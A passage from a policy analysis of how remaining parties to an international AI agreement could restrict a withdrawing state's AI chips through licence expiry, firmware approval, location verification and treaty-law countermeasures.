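If a state has 100,000 chips on 90-day licences, about 1,100 chips stop each day and the state has 4.5 million chip-days left. At about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day, the figure used above for throttling, that is 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The remaining compute would be enough to train GPT-4 six times but would cover only 27% of Grok 4's training, and the largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger. A state could finish a run of Grok 4's size only if it had completed about three quarters of it before announcing its withdrawal.

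Refusing new licences builds pressure slowly. After 30 days a third of the chips have stopped, but the state has lost only the equivalent of five days of its full computing power. It would have lost 15 days under a half-speed cap on every chip from the first day. The two losses become equal on day 90, at 45 days each, and after that the refusal is harsher. A state that changes its mind in the first month loses little, which is useful if the remaining parties mainly want to leave time for talks.

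All of this assumes that the expiry dates are spread out. If the state renewed every licence the day before the refusal, all 100,000 chips would run for the full 90 days, doubling the remaining compute to 9 million chip-days, or 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The restriction would also no longer be gradual, because every chip would stop at once. The licensing authority could prevent this by fixing each chip's renewal date in advance and not renewing early.

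### How long a licence should last

The table quantifies the trade-off between quick leverage and exposure to missed renewals for 100,000 chips with evenly spread expiry dates. The third column assumes that the refusal begins on the day the state gives three months' notice, and the last assumes that owners hold no spare licences.

| Licence length | Compute left after a refusal | Chips still running when notice ends | Chips stopped by a three-day failure to renew |
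|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | None | 43% |
| 30 days | 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | None | 10% |
| 90 days | 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP | None | 3% |
| 1 year | 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 75% | Under 1% |

The example licence in Petrie's firmware design is close to the top row, and would leave the state about as much compute as the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Yearly licences would leave it enough to train a Grok 4, and three quarters of its chips would still be running when its withdrawal took legal effect.

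Licences much shorter than the notice period also give the remaining parties time to negotiate before they have to stop renewing. With 30-day licences and three months' notice, they could renew as normal for two months, then stop, and every chip would still stop by the date of exit. With 90-day licences, they would have to refuse renewals from the first day to get the same result. If the treaty entitled the withdrawing state to renewals until its notice ran out, refusals could begin only then, and the last chips with 90-day licences would stop about six months after the announcement.

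Weekly licences, however, need renewing 52 times a year. At any renewal, an official who wants a concession on an unrelated matter, or a clerk who makes a mistake, can halt a large share of a country's AI chips within days. Governments would plan for that by building up reserves or looking for ways round the controls, and both would weaken the measure before anyone needs it.

The hardware may rule out very short licences. Petrie suggests that a chip could record each used licence by blowing a one-time fuse, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each licence used one fuse and the chip had 100 to spare, weekly licences would exhaust them in about two years, while 90-day licences would take almost 25.

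### Stocking up before giving notice

A state that plans to withdraw can stockpile licences first. Petrie raises this possibility for owners who expect a halt in approvals. His licences count clock cycles, not dates, so a spare one does not run down until someone loads it. In the example, one spare 90-day licence for each of the 100,000 chips would add 9 million chip-days to the original 4.5 million. The state could then do three times as much computing after the refusal, about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

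Petrie's remedy for stockpiling is attestation, in which a chip signs a report about itself with its own secret key. The authority would issue new licences only after the chips had reported using the old ones. This would limit the stockpile, but owners would still need some reserve, because a hospital or a bank needs a spare licence in case its connection to the authority fails. A withdrawing state could use the same reserve to keep its chips running after a refusal. If owners could hold 30 days' worth of licences, the remaining parties would have to assume that the state held all 30, and that a refusal would not restrict its chips for the first 30 days.

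Licences with calendar dates would solve more of the problem, since a licence for March can't be used in June. They need a clock inside the chip's security hardware that the owner can't turn back, and a firmware update alone may not provide one.

The authority could also attach conditions to renewal. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing a chip's licence only once auditors have evidence that its recent use complied with the rules. After a withdrawal, the remaining parties could keep renewing licences for data centres that still admitted inspectors and stop renewing them for the others.

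### When everyone's chips need the same signature

Licences for individual chips let the remaining parties refuse one state and renew for everybody else. Aarne and Petrie also describe a form of expiry that applies to all chips alike. In this scheme, every chip runs firmware containing the agreement's current rules, and a small group of major states or blocs, the "approvers", must all sign each new version. Each version expires after perhaps three months, and the chip locks if its owner hasn't installed a newer one by then. This makes owners accept new rules and security fixes. Versions might last only a month at first, while engineers are still finding faults, and longer as the firmware becomes more reliable.

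If talks on the next version failed, however, every chip under the agreement would lock, including those of states not involved in the dispute. Aarne and Petrie warn that this would make the system unstable and could let an approver extract excessive concessions in return for signing. They think it would be especially dangerous if one approver had found a way to bypass the controls on its own chips, because it could then refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. A withdrawing state that was also an approver would have a strong reason to look for such a method before giving notice.

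Their remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the life of the current version when they can't all agree on a new one. How many signatures this takes decides who has power after a withdrawal. Suppose there are three approvers and one leaves:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Can the withdrawing state extend? | Can the other two extend? |
|---|---|---|
| One | Yes, alone | Yes |
| Two | Only with help from one of them | Yes, together |
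| Three | Only if both agree | Only if the withdrawing state agrees |

Requiring two signatures looks best for the remaining parties, who could keep their own chips running while the withdrawing state could not. Aarne and Petrie point out that the same rule would let any two approvers withhold an extension from the third to force concessions on another issue. An extension is also a signed file that anyone can copy, so if it renews a firmware version without naming particular chips, the withdrawing state could install the others' extension on its own machines. To prevent this, the remaining parties would have to address each extension to named chips, which would make it an operating licence.

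An approver could also cheat by agreeing to a stricter version and secretly extending the looser old one for some of its data centres. Requiring more signatures or having chips report which version they run would help against this. A more speculative suggestion is to keep each approver's signing key inside a secure device that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two conflicting versions.

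Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a large majority of states change the rules over the objections of the rest. A majority could then write a rule that throttled the type of chip one state mainly uses. They treat this chiefly as a danger, and expect major states to insist on a veto against it. But the remaining parties would want to do roughly the same thing to a withdrawing state. A veto that persuades a major power to join would therefore also protect it from graduated restrictions when it leaves.

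### Falling back to basic rules

Aarne and Petrie propose that a chip revert to a restrictive "baseline ruleset" when its firmware expires, rather than stop altogether. The ruleset could allow any computation in a small enough cluster with slow enough connections. It could also permanently allow work that the authorities had once approved, such as answering users' requests with a model they had judged safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. The 1% fallback in the RAND design slows all work equally, whereas a baseline ruleset would treat kinds of work differently, so a hospital could still run its scan-reading software at full speed on a chip that could no longer join a large training run.

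Each renewal would then matter much less. Aarne and Petrie think that a generous baseline could make the extension rule unnecessary, and that states might accept losing their veto over new rules if the worst outcome was a return to the baseline. A veto that covered only research chips would also be easier to defend, since one state's refusal would no longer endanger everyone's public services.

If chips without valid licences can still run approved services, a withdrawing state has more time to train models. Suppose 50,000 of its 100,000 chips run approved services and the other 50,000 are training a model when the remaining parties stop renewing 90-day licences, which expire at an even rate. As licences expire, the state can move its services onto the unlicensed chips and use those with valid licences for training. Training would continue at full scale for 45 days, then shrink to zero by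 day 90. It would use about 3.4 million chip-days, 50% more than if the state had left each job on its original chips. Refusing renewals only for the training chips would prevent the swap, provided that the authority knew which they were and the other chips could not train models.

Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline ruleset to be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware, and suggest that engineers might add it later. They also doubt that any major state would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, even if the rest of its computing kept working. A government that had left the agreement to do that research would still have a strong reason to break the controls.

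## Disabling chips in part of a territory

If the remaining parties throttle chips nationwide, a withdrawing state can protect a training run by moving chips to it from public services. They could instead disable only the chips in one province, company or data centre. This would require a registry of chip locations, a reliable way to check it, and a rule that makes a chip's permission to run depend on its location.

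The rule is easy to enforce if the chips already need operating licences. The authority looks up which chips are at the chosen site and stops renewing their licences, so the chips don't need to detect their own location. Chips could also enforce the rule themselves. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. In a milder version, the chip only loses some of its link speed until the owner explains the failed verification. Many inkjet printers already have a similar restriction and reject cartridges from other parts of the world.

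### A record of every chip

The registry would list each chip's serial number, its owner and the site where it runs. The United States doesn't have one for the chips it exports. The Commerce Department's export-control agency has no reliable way to know where they end up, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

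Small errors in the chip registry would matter. Suppose a state has 200,000 chips, 20,000 of them at a site that the remaining parties want to stop, and 2% of the registry's entries give the wrong site. About 400 chips at the target would keep running. If the errors are spread evenly, about 360 chips elsewhere would stop, and each stoppage could interrupt a service or a training run that the remaining parties meant to leave alone.

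Restricting a company is harder than restricting a site. A company can sell or lease its chips to a new firm in an afternoon without moving them, and a location check would not reveal the transfer. Moving 20,000 chips to another building takes weeks, and inspectors or satellites might detect the move.

### Timing a chip's reply

IAPS considers delay-based checks the most promising way to keep a registry honest. They work as follows:

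1. A landmark, which is a server in a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that it holds and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied.
4. The landmark halves the round-trip time and multiplies it by 200 km per millisecond, roughly the speed of a signal in optical fibre. The chip can't be farther away than that.

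If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 1.2 milliseconds, the signal took at most 0.6 milliseconds each way. At 200 km per millisecond, the chip is within 0.6 × 200 = 120 km. A reply from Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, would take at least 3 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be there. But Johor, the Malaysian state just across the water and the site of many new data centres, also lies within 120 km.

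The next table gives the shortest possible round trip between pairs of places. The first three distances are examples from IAPS.

| Places | Distance | Shortest round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Qingdao and Seoul | 600 km | 6 ms |
| Singapore and Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms |
| Gdańsk and Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms |
| Two neighbouring data centres | 0.5 km | 0.005 ms |

Network delay can easily vary by 0.1 milliseconds in ordinary traffic, which corresponds to 10 km. The method can therefore distinguish between most countries, and between provinces whose data centres are well apart, but not between two buildings on the same street. IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are precise to between about 10 and 1,000 km. The best research systems achieve a median error below 10 km, but only with excellent landmark coverage.

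Cables also follow indirect routes. In IAPS's example, a message from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, although Moscow and New York are 7,500 km apart. Even with no other delay, the check could show only that the sender is within 11,050 km of New York.

An operator can always delay a chip's replies, which makes the chip look farther away. Adding 10 milliseconds to the round trip adds 1,000 km to the chip's estimated maximum distance. If the remaining parties disabled only chips shown to be in the target province, operators there would delay every reply to keep their chips running. The remaining parties would therefore have to require proof that each chip was in a permitted place, and disable any chip that lacked it.

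That rule could disable chips that are in permitted places. IAPS's trials with real network delays suggest that chips near a landmark would often reply too slowly to prove they are near it, perhaps in more than half of all cases. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* also reports frequent false alarms. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply would remove some of them, because the delay from congestion varies between tests. Engineers can also estimate the usual delay on each route and correct for it. But an operator could then use a private fibre line to make its chips reply faster than the estimate assumes, and they would appear nearer than they are.

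Relying on landmarks is a bigger problem after a withdrawal than in ordinary export control. The remaining parties need landmarks inside the withdrawing state to tell one province from another, and its government can unplug them or block their messages. Every chip in the country would then fail the check. If the rule stops chips that fail, a measure against one province becomes a full shutdown, and the government can blame the remaining parties for it. If the rule lets them run, the measure has no effect. The authority can avoid this choice by withholding licences by serial number, but it then has to rely on the last records it could check.

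A government can also attack the chip's secret key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel write that someone with physical access might extract the key and use it to make another machine, in a permitted place, answer for the chip. They propose recognising each chip by its physical quirks instead, and their prototype re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests. Satellite positioning is accurate to a few metres in the open, but it works badly inside data centres, and researchers have faked its signals with about $200 of equipment.

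The remaining parties could not single out one building using signal delay alone. O'Gara and colleagues describe encrypted links that could let chips prove which other chips they connect to. An authority might use these proofs to sort chips into clusters and disable one cluster without knowing its exact location. Otherwise, it would depend on inspectors' records from before the withdrawal.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

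Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud providers to install Fleet Intelligence, a tool that already estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail them, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The Chip Security Act would add a legal duty.

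Representative Bill Huizenga (2026) offered a version of the bill in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre chips, meaning some reliable way to find out whether anyone has illegally diverted them. Commerce could choose delay-based location checks, on-site audits, statements from a trusted operator that all its chips are accounted for, or another method it finds convincing. The bill's text does not require location checks or disablement.

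Under a clause on interpretation, nothing in the text directs Commerce to require location checks that need new hardware, or features that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing limits what a device does based on its location. The clause doesn't forbid such features or change the department's other enforcement powers.

The registry is also optional. Commerce "may" keep a record of each chip's location and user. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) argues that Commerce should be required to keep these records because they could later help verify a treaty. The March version of the bill, as she quotes it, required Commerce to make companies report when they could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be. The June version only permits Commerce to do so.

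The requirement has two limits that would matter in a dispute over withdrawal. It applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it does not cover chips that stay where they are now. It also exempts chips in the United States, so if the United States left an AI agreement, the Act would have given the other parties no information about those chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that it would cost the government about $12 million up to 2031. Beijing questioned Nvidia in 2025 about suspected remote controls in its chips, and has since denounced the plan to add the Act and two other measures to the defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to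 global supply chains* (July 2026).

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers circulated revised wording in November and that the leaders of both parties in the House backed adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the restrictions on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported the same day that Congress was still considering bills that would require location trackers on some chips. Requiring trackers would be stricter than the June text, and the final wording could follow either version. If the bill became law in December 2026 with the deadline from the June text, Commerce would have until December 2027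 to impose the requirement.

### Hospitals, hosts and borders

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, of which 2,000 serve hospitals and 8,000 train a laboratory's model. Disabling the whole site would leave the hospitals without their scan-reading software. If only the 8,000 training chips were disabled, by serial number, the operator could give the other 2,000 to the laboratory. The remaining parties could also cut the links between those 2,000 chips, which would make them poorly suited to training but still adequate for the hospitals.

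Software that recognises what a chip is doing might help. Ansari cites classifiers that distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. The operators in those tests cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work. Advance warning would let the hospitals move their computing elsewhere, but the laboratory could do the same.

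Exempting hospitals' chips gives a government a reason to house other chips alongside them. A government planning to leave an agreement could put its laboratory's chips in hospital data centres a year beforehand.

Armed forces also use commercial data centres, which makes the choice harder still, because the same building may run an army's supply planning and a city's emergency calls. The law of war lets an attacker treat a civilian building as a military target if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it brings a definite military advantage. It also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with that advantage. But those rules apply in armed conflict, and lawyers disagree about whether stopping a computer without damaging it counts as an attack. The remaining parties could still adopt a similar comparison as policy, and refuse to stop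 a mixed site unless the benefit of preventing training there outweighed the harm of cutting off its other services. They might reasonably leave purely military sites alone, because a government whose army's computers fail may think an attack is coming.

A rule based on territory does not cover chips that the withdrawing state's companies use abroad. If the host country is one of the remaining parties, it can use its own law to order the data centre to cut those companies off, which requires no special function in the chips. A neutral host may refuse. Disabling its data centre remotely would then punish a state that had not withdrawn from the agreement, and would probably disrupt the work of the host's own companies.

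The reverse case is a foreign cloud company with a data centre inside the withdrawing state. The company could simply stop serving the laboratory, which is easier than having a foreign authority disable the company's chips. The government might respond by seizing the data centre. To prepare for that, the remaining parties could give foreign companies' chips shorter licences and renew them as long as the company kept control of the data centre and admitted inspectors. The chips would then stop working within days of a seizure.

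Disputed territory makes the choice of which chips to disable a political one. If the remaining parties disable chips "in the withdrawing state" and include a region that a neighbour also claims, they appear to recognise the withdrawing state's claim. If they leave the region out, they appear to reject that claim, and the state could put its laboratory there. The remaining parties could avoid much of this by listing sites or serial numbers instead of provinces. They would still have to decide whether to include each data centre in the region, but they would not have to decide who owns the land.

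### Two services that depended on place

A government that degrades a service for everyone to deny it to a few can also hamper its own forces, as happened with the Global Positioning System (GPS). Until 2000 the United States added errors to the civilian signal, under a policy called Selective Availability, so that a civilian receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. Military receivers had the keys to correct the errors. During the Gulf War of 1990–91 the Pentagon switched the errors off because its troops were short of military receivers and carried civilian ones.

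Users also found a way around the policy. A station that knows its exact position can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers, and the US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships. President Clinton ended the worldwide degradation in May 2000, saying that the United States had shown it could deny GPS region by region when its security was at stake. In practice, this mostly means jamming the civilian signal near a battlefield. The remaining parties would have to separate civilians from soldiers within the same region, which the United States never had to do.

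Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, comes closer to regional disablement because the company decides where its terminals work. Ukrainian forces have relied on it since 2022. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, that Musk had coverage switched off near Crimea to stop a Ukrainian naval drone attack. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused a request to extend it. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered coverage cut in parts of southern Ukraine during the counteroffensive of autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukrainian soldiers reported losing their connections that autumn as they advanced into territory that Russia had held.

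Outsiders who saw a terminal stop working could not tell whether the cause was a deliberate decision, a fault, or a map that lagged behind the front line. A geographic limit also affects both armies in an area alike. In early 2026 Ukraine and SpaceX introduced a list of approved terminals to cut off those that Russian troops were using. This kept the service running in the area while blocking individual devices, but it required a registry.

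### What a regional step spares, and what it gives away

Suppose a withdrawing state has 200,000 chips, half of them training a model at two large sites and half running services across the country. Shutting down the two sites removes as much compute as a nationwide half-speed cap, but it stops the training and leaves the services running at full speed. To restart training, the government would have to take chips from hospitals and banks. If those chips are spread across many small sites, training would also be slower because the links between sites are weaker.

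The government can still make that choice, but only openly, and its citizens would know who took the chips. Other provinces and foreign companies that have nothing to do with the model also keep their chips running. A nationwide throttle would slow those chips too unless the authority wrote exceptions into their licences, which would require the same registry.

Disabling chips in only part of a territory gives the withdrawing state a list of targets, which it can compare with its own list of sites. If the targets include a secret site, the state learns that the site has been discovered and can start looking for an informant or hiding the heat that satellites detect. If a secret site is missing from the targets, it may be the safest place for the model.

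If the remaining parties leave a site out of one step, the state learns little, because they might know about the site and be holding it back for a later step. Repeated omissions are more informative, so the more steps the remaining parties take, the more the state learns about which sites they have missed. Suppose the state thinks there is a 50% chance that the others know about a site, and a 70% chance that they would include a known site in any given step. After one step without it, the chance that they don't know about it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 77%. After two, it is about 92%.

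They could list only the sites that the state declared while it was a member. This would reveal nothing new to the state, but undeclared sites would keep running.

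## Lawful withdrawal, breach and proportionate response

A government that gives proper notice and keeps its promises until it leaves has done nothing legally wrong by withdrawing. Governments usually justify pressure such as chip restrictions by pointing out that the other state broke the law first. Here the remaining parties would need a different justification, whichever chips they restrict.

### The right to leave

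The main rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). China is a party, and the United States signed but never ratified the convention. The United States still accepts much of the text as customary law, the rules that bind states through their settled practice.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the other parties consent. The treaty then stays in force among the others, as ClientEarth's *Energy Charter Treaty Reform* explains. If a treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, Article 56 allows a state to leave only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause, and the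 UN took the view that it could not leave unless every other party agreed.

Arms control treaties usually have an exit clause, and the best-known model is Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). A party may leave if it "decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council and state what those events are, but the clause gives nobody else the power to reject its reasons.

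Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state can revoke its notice at any time before the withdrawal takes effect, so a government that changes its mind under pressure from graduated restrictions doesn't have to negotiate readmission. Under Article 70, withdrawal releases the departing state and the remaining parties from future obligations to each other. If the remaining parties had promised to keep renewing the state's operating licences, that promise normally ends on the day of exit. Existing rights and liabilities continue, so the state is still responsible for any breach it committed as a member.

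Article 70 applies only if the treaty doesn't provide otherwise, and some treaties do. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a state leaves, according to Haynes Boone's *ECT Withdrawals*. States can therefore agree in advance to obligations that continue after they withdraw, even if they later object to them.

### When leaving becomes a breach

If a state turns inspectors away during its notice period, the seriousness of the breach determines how the other parties may respond. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Refusing inspections would probably be a material breach on both grounds.

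The other parties may then unanimously suspend or end the treaty with the offending state. Any one of them may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, a condition that lawyers usually illustrate with disarmament treaties. An agreement that caps AI training would probably meet this condition, since each party limits its training only because the others do.

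Article 60 only lets the other parties stop keeping their own promises under the agreement, such as a promise to sell chips. They must normally give written notice and wait three months for objections, though the wait can be shorter in cases of special urgency. To break any other obligation to the breaching state, they must rely on the law of countermeasures.

### What a countermeasure requires

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules on countermeasures in Articles 49 to 53 of its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but courts often apply them as customary law. The first condition is that the other state has already acted unlawfully. The Commission's commentary, reprinted with later cases in *Countermeasures*, adds that a state that takes countermeasures after wrongly judging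 that this condition is met is itself responsible for breaking the law. If the remaining parties halved the speed of a state's chips because they suspected a hidden training run, and no such run existed, they would be in breach.

Countermeasures may aim only to make a state stop its unlawful act and repair the damage, not to punish it, and they must end once the state complies. Before acting, the injured state must call on the other to comply, announce its decision and offer to negotiate. It can skip the announcement and the offer for urgent measures that preserve its rights. That exception might cover a freeze on early licence renewals, since a state with advance warning could stockpile.

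Countermeasures should also be reversible as far as possible. Withholding a licence meets this standard because the authority can issue it later. Permanently disabling a chip would not meet the standard if disabling it temporarily would have worked.

A countermeasure may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, so a shutdown that stopped hospitals from treating patients would be hard to defend. It also may not override the rights of third parties. Mexico defended a tax on soft drinks as a countermeasure against the United States, but an arbitral tribunal rejected the defence in 2008 in a case brought by Corn Products International, an American company. The tribunal found that the North American trade agreement gave investors rights of their own, which a dispute between governments could not remove. A company from a withdrawing state might make the same argument if a remaining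 party cut off a data centre that the company had built on that party's territory.

Countermeasures are lawful only in response to an unlawful act, so a lawful withdrawal gives no ground for them, even if the other parties think it is dangerous and fear what the state may do next. A breach committed before the withdrawal does give grounds, because the commentary to the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allows countermeasures to obtain reparation after the unlawful conduct has stopped. If inspectors found that a former member had secretly trained a model above the agreed limit while it was a party, the others could demand that it delete the model and restrict its access to chips, in proportion to the breach, until it did.

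### Proportionality in the Air Service case

In 1978 Pan Am, an American airline, wanted to fly from the US west coast to Paris through London, where its passengers would change to a smaller plane. France argued that its 1946 air agreement with the United States did not allow the change. In May French police surrounded a Pan Am plane when it landed in Paris, and it had to return to London with its passengers still on board.

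The United States responded first by ordering French airlines to file their flight schedules, which was a small burden. It then ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles from 12 July. The two governments agreed on arbitration on 11 July, so the second order never took effect.

The tribunal found that Pan Am had been entitled to change planes and, by a majority, that the American response was lawful. In the key passage, reprinted in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, the tribunal required "some degree of equivalence" between breach and response but accepted that it could only estimate this. It did not think comparing the airlines' losses was enough, so it also weighed the principle at stake, because the United States had similar agreements with many other countries and a concession to France could have weakened them all. The American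 measure probably cost the French airlines more than the original ban had cost Pan Am, but the tribunal did not find it "clearly disproportionate". One of the three arbitrators, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts about this.

Suppose a party to an AI agreement turns inspectors away from a data centre that holds 10,000 of its 100,000 chips. The others respond by capping all 100,000 chips at half speed, which removes five times as much compute as that data centre contains. By the tribunal's reasoning, the cap could still be proportionate, because an agreement that lets one member refuse inspections may not survive for long.

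A full shutdown would be much harder to defend. In 1997, in a dispute over a dam project on the Danube, the International Court of Justice found that Hungary had broken its treaty with Czechoslovakia by abandoning the works. The court still held that Czechoslovakia's response, diverting most of the river, was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a shared resource. A state whose hospitals, banks and power grid stopped along with its AI laboratories could cite that judgment, but it would have to show that chips it owns deserve similar protection to a shared river.

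The Air Service tribunal also warned that countermeasures risk provoking a further reaction and making the conflict worse, and called them "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". A state has no right to answer a lawful countermeasure with one of its own, because countermeasures are allowed only in response to unlawful acts. But each government at first judges for itself whether the other broke the law, and France and the United States each believed that the other had. A tribunal settled their dispute within months. The remaining parties and a withdrawing state would need to agree on a tribunal beforehand, and the withdrawing state might not accept its authority after leaving.

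### Unfriendly but lawful measures

Even without a breach, the remaining parties can respond with retorsion, which is conduct that harms or offends another state without breaking any obligation to it. The examples in *Countermeasures* include embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. Refusing export licences for new chips would normally count as retorsion too. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid export bans between members, but they have an exception for essential security interests, which governments interpret broadly.

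In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States had acted unlawfully by stopping aid to Nicaragua, cutting its sugar quota by 90% and imposing a trade embargo. The court did not consider these measures unlawful intervention under customary law, but it found that the embargo violated a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries. On the day it announced the embargo, the United States had also given notice to end the treaty, but the notice period was a year, so the treaty was still in force.

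If the agreement entitles members to buy chips or have their licences renewed, the remaining parties would themselves breach it by refusing either during the notice period, and the withdrawing state would then have grounds for countermeasures of its own.

Once the withdrawal has taken effect, it matters whether a restriction involves taking an action or ceasing one. An authority that stops renewing licences withholds approval that it no longer has to give, but one that sends a command to slow down or stop a chip interferes with a machine in another state's territory. Governments disagree about whether such remote interference is unlawful in itself. Britain has argued since 2018 that international law has no separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace that would forbid it, while France takes the opposite view. No court has ruled on whether withholding licences is still ordinary economic pressure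 when it stops most of a country's AI chips.

Contracts could supply part of the legal basis. A buyer who accepts that a chip needs a periodic licence has little ground to object to that requirement, but may well have a claim if the authority refuses renewal for a reason the contract didn't mention. The sale terms would have to list the buyer's country leaving the agreement as a reason for refusal. Even then, they would bind only the buyer, and the withdrawing government could pass a law declaring them void. The chips would still stop working, but the government could tell its public and its courts that the stoppage was illegal.

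The next table shows how the legal position changes over time, assuming the agreement promises members licence renewals and has no clause on restrictions after withdrawal.

| Restriction | Notice period, state complies | Notice period, state commits a breach | After a lawful exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing export licences | Lawful unless the agreement or a trade treaty promises supply | Lawful, or defensible as a countermeasure | Lawful unless a trade treaty forbids it |
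| Not renewing operating licences | Breach by the remaining parties | Defensible if proportionate | Probably lawful, but untested |
| Remote command to slow or stop chips | Probably unlawful | Defensible if proportionate | Disputed |

### Rules that include the steps

The remaining parties would have a stronger legal basis for the restrictions if the agreement itself listed them. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), adopted in 1956, includes an early list of this kind. Under Article XII.C, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the agency's Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the non-compliance immediately and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state doesn't fully correct it within a reasonable time, the Board may curtail or suspend assistance and ask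 for the return of materials and equipment. The agency can also suspend the state's membership rights.

The order of these steps is sensible, but they are weak against a state that doesn't depend on the agency's help, and the Board can only ask for equipment back. They also apply only to non-compliance, so a state that has kept its promises can leave without triggering them. American law goes further. Under the Atomic Energy Act, most agreements to supply nuclear technology to other countries must let the United States demand its materials and equipment back if the buyer ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. The buyer accepts this condition when it signs, and the condition covers only what it received.

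*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft agreement for AI. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor every cluster of more than 16 H100-class chips.

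Article XV of the draft borrows the NPT's "extraordinary events" clause but requires twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year, the withdrawing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move all its monitored chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment out of its territory, to a place the coalition's Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. The draft's web version, If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV*, has the same terms. Scher and colleagues found little precedent for such conditions.

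This is close to a full shutdown that the withdrawing state must carry out itself. A state with 100,000 chips in large data centres would lose practically all of them, including those that run public services, and could not restart any it had destroyed. The clause also means that a state that keeps its chips during the notice year breaks the agreement while still a party, which gives the other parties the unlawful act they need to justify countermeasures.

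The draft's graduated steps apply to violations and dangerous AI projects, not to withdrawal itself. Under Article XI, a party accused of non-compliance must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it may require more monitoring, restrict the party's AI activities, make it give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII. Protective Actions range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, so except in emergencies, measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council must come first. A state that takes Protective Actions must publish what it is targeting and when it will stop.

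Article XII applies to non-members and continues to apply to a state that has withdrawn. Members also promise not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action. A state that has withdrawn could argue that this promise expired with its membership, because the withdrawal clause preserves Article XII without specifically mentioning the promise. Consent given years earlier is also a weak basis for an airstrike, since the UN Charter's ban on force overrides other treaties. The draft relies on self-defence, but most governments don't accept that self-defence covers a threat still years away.

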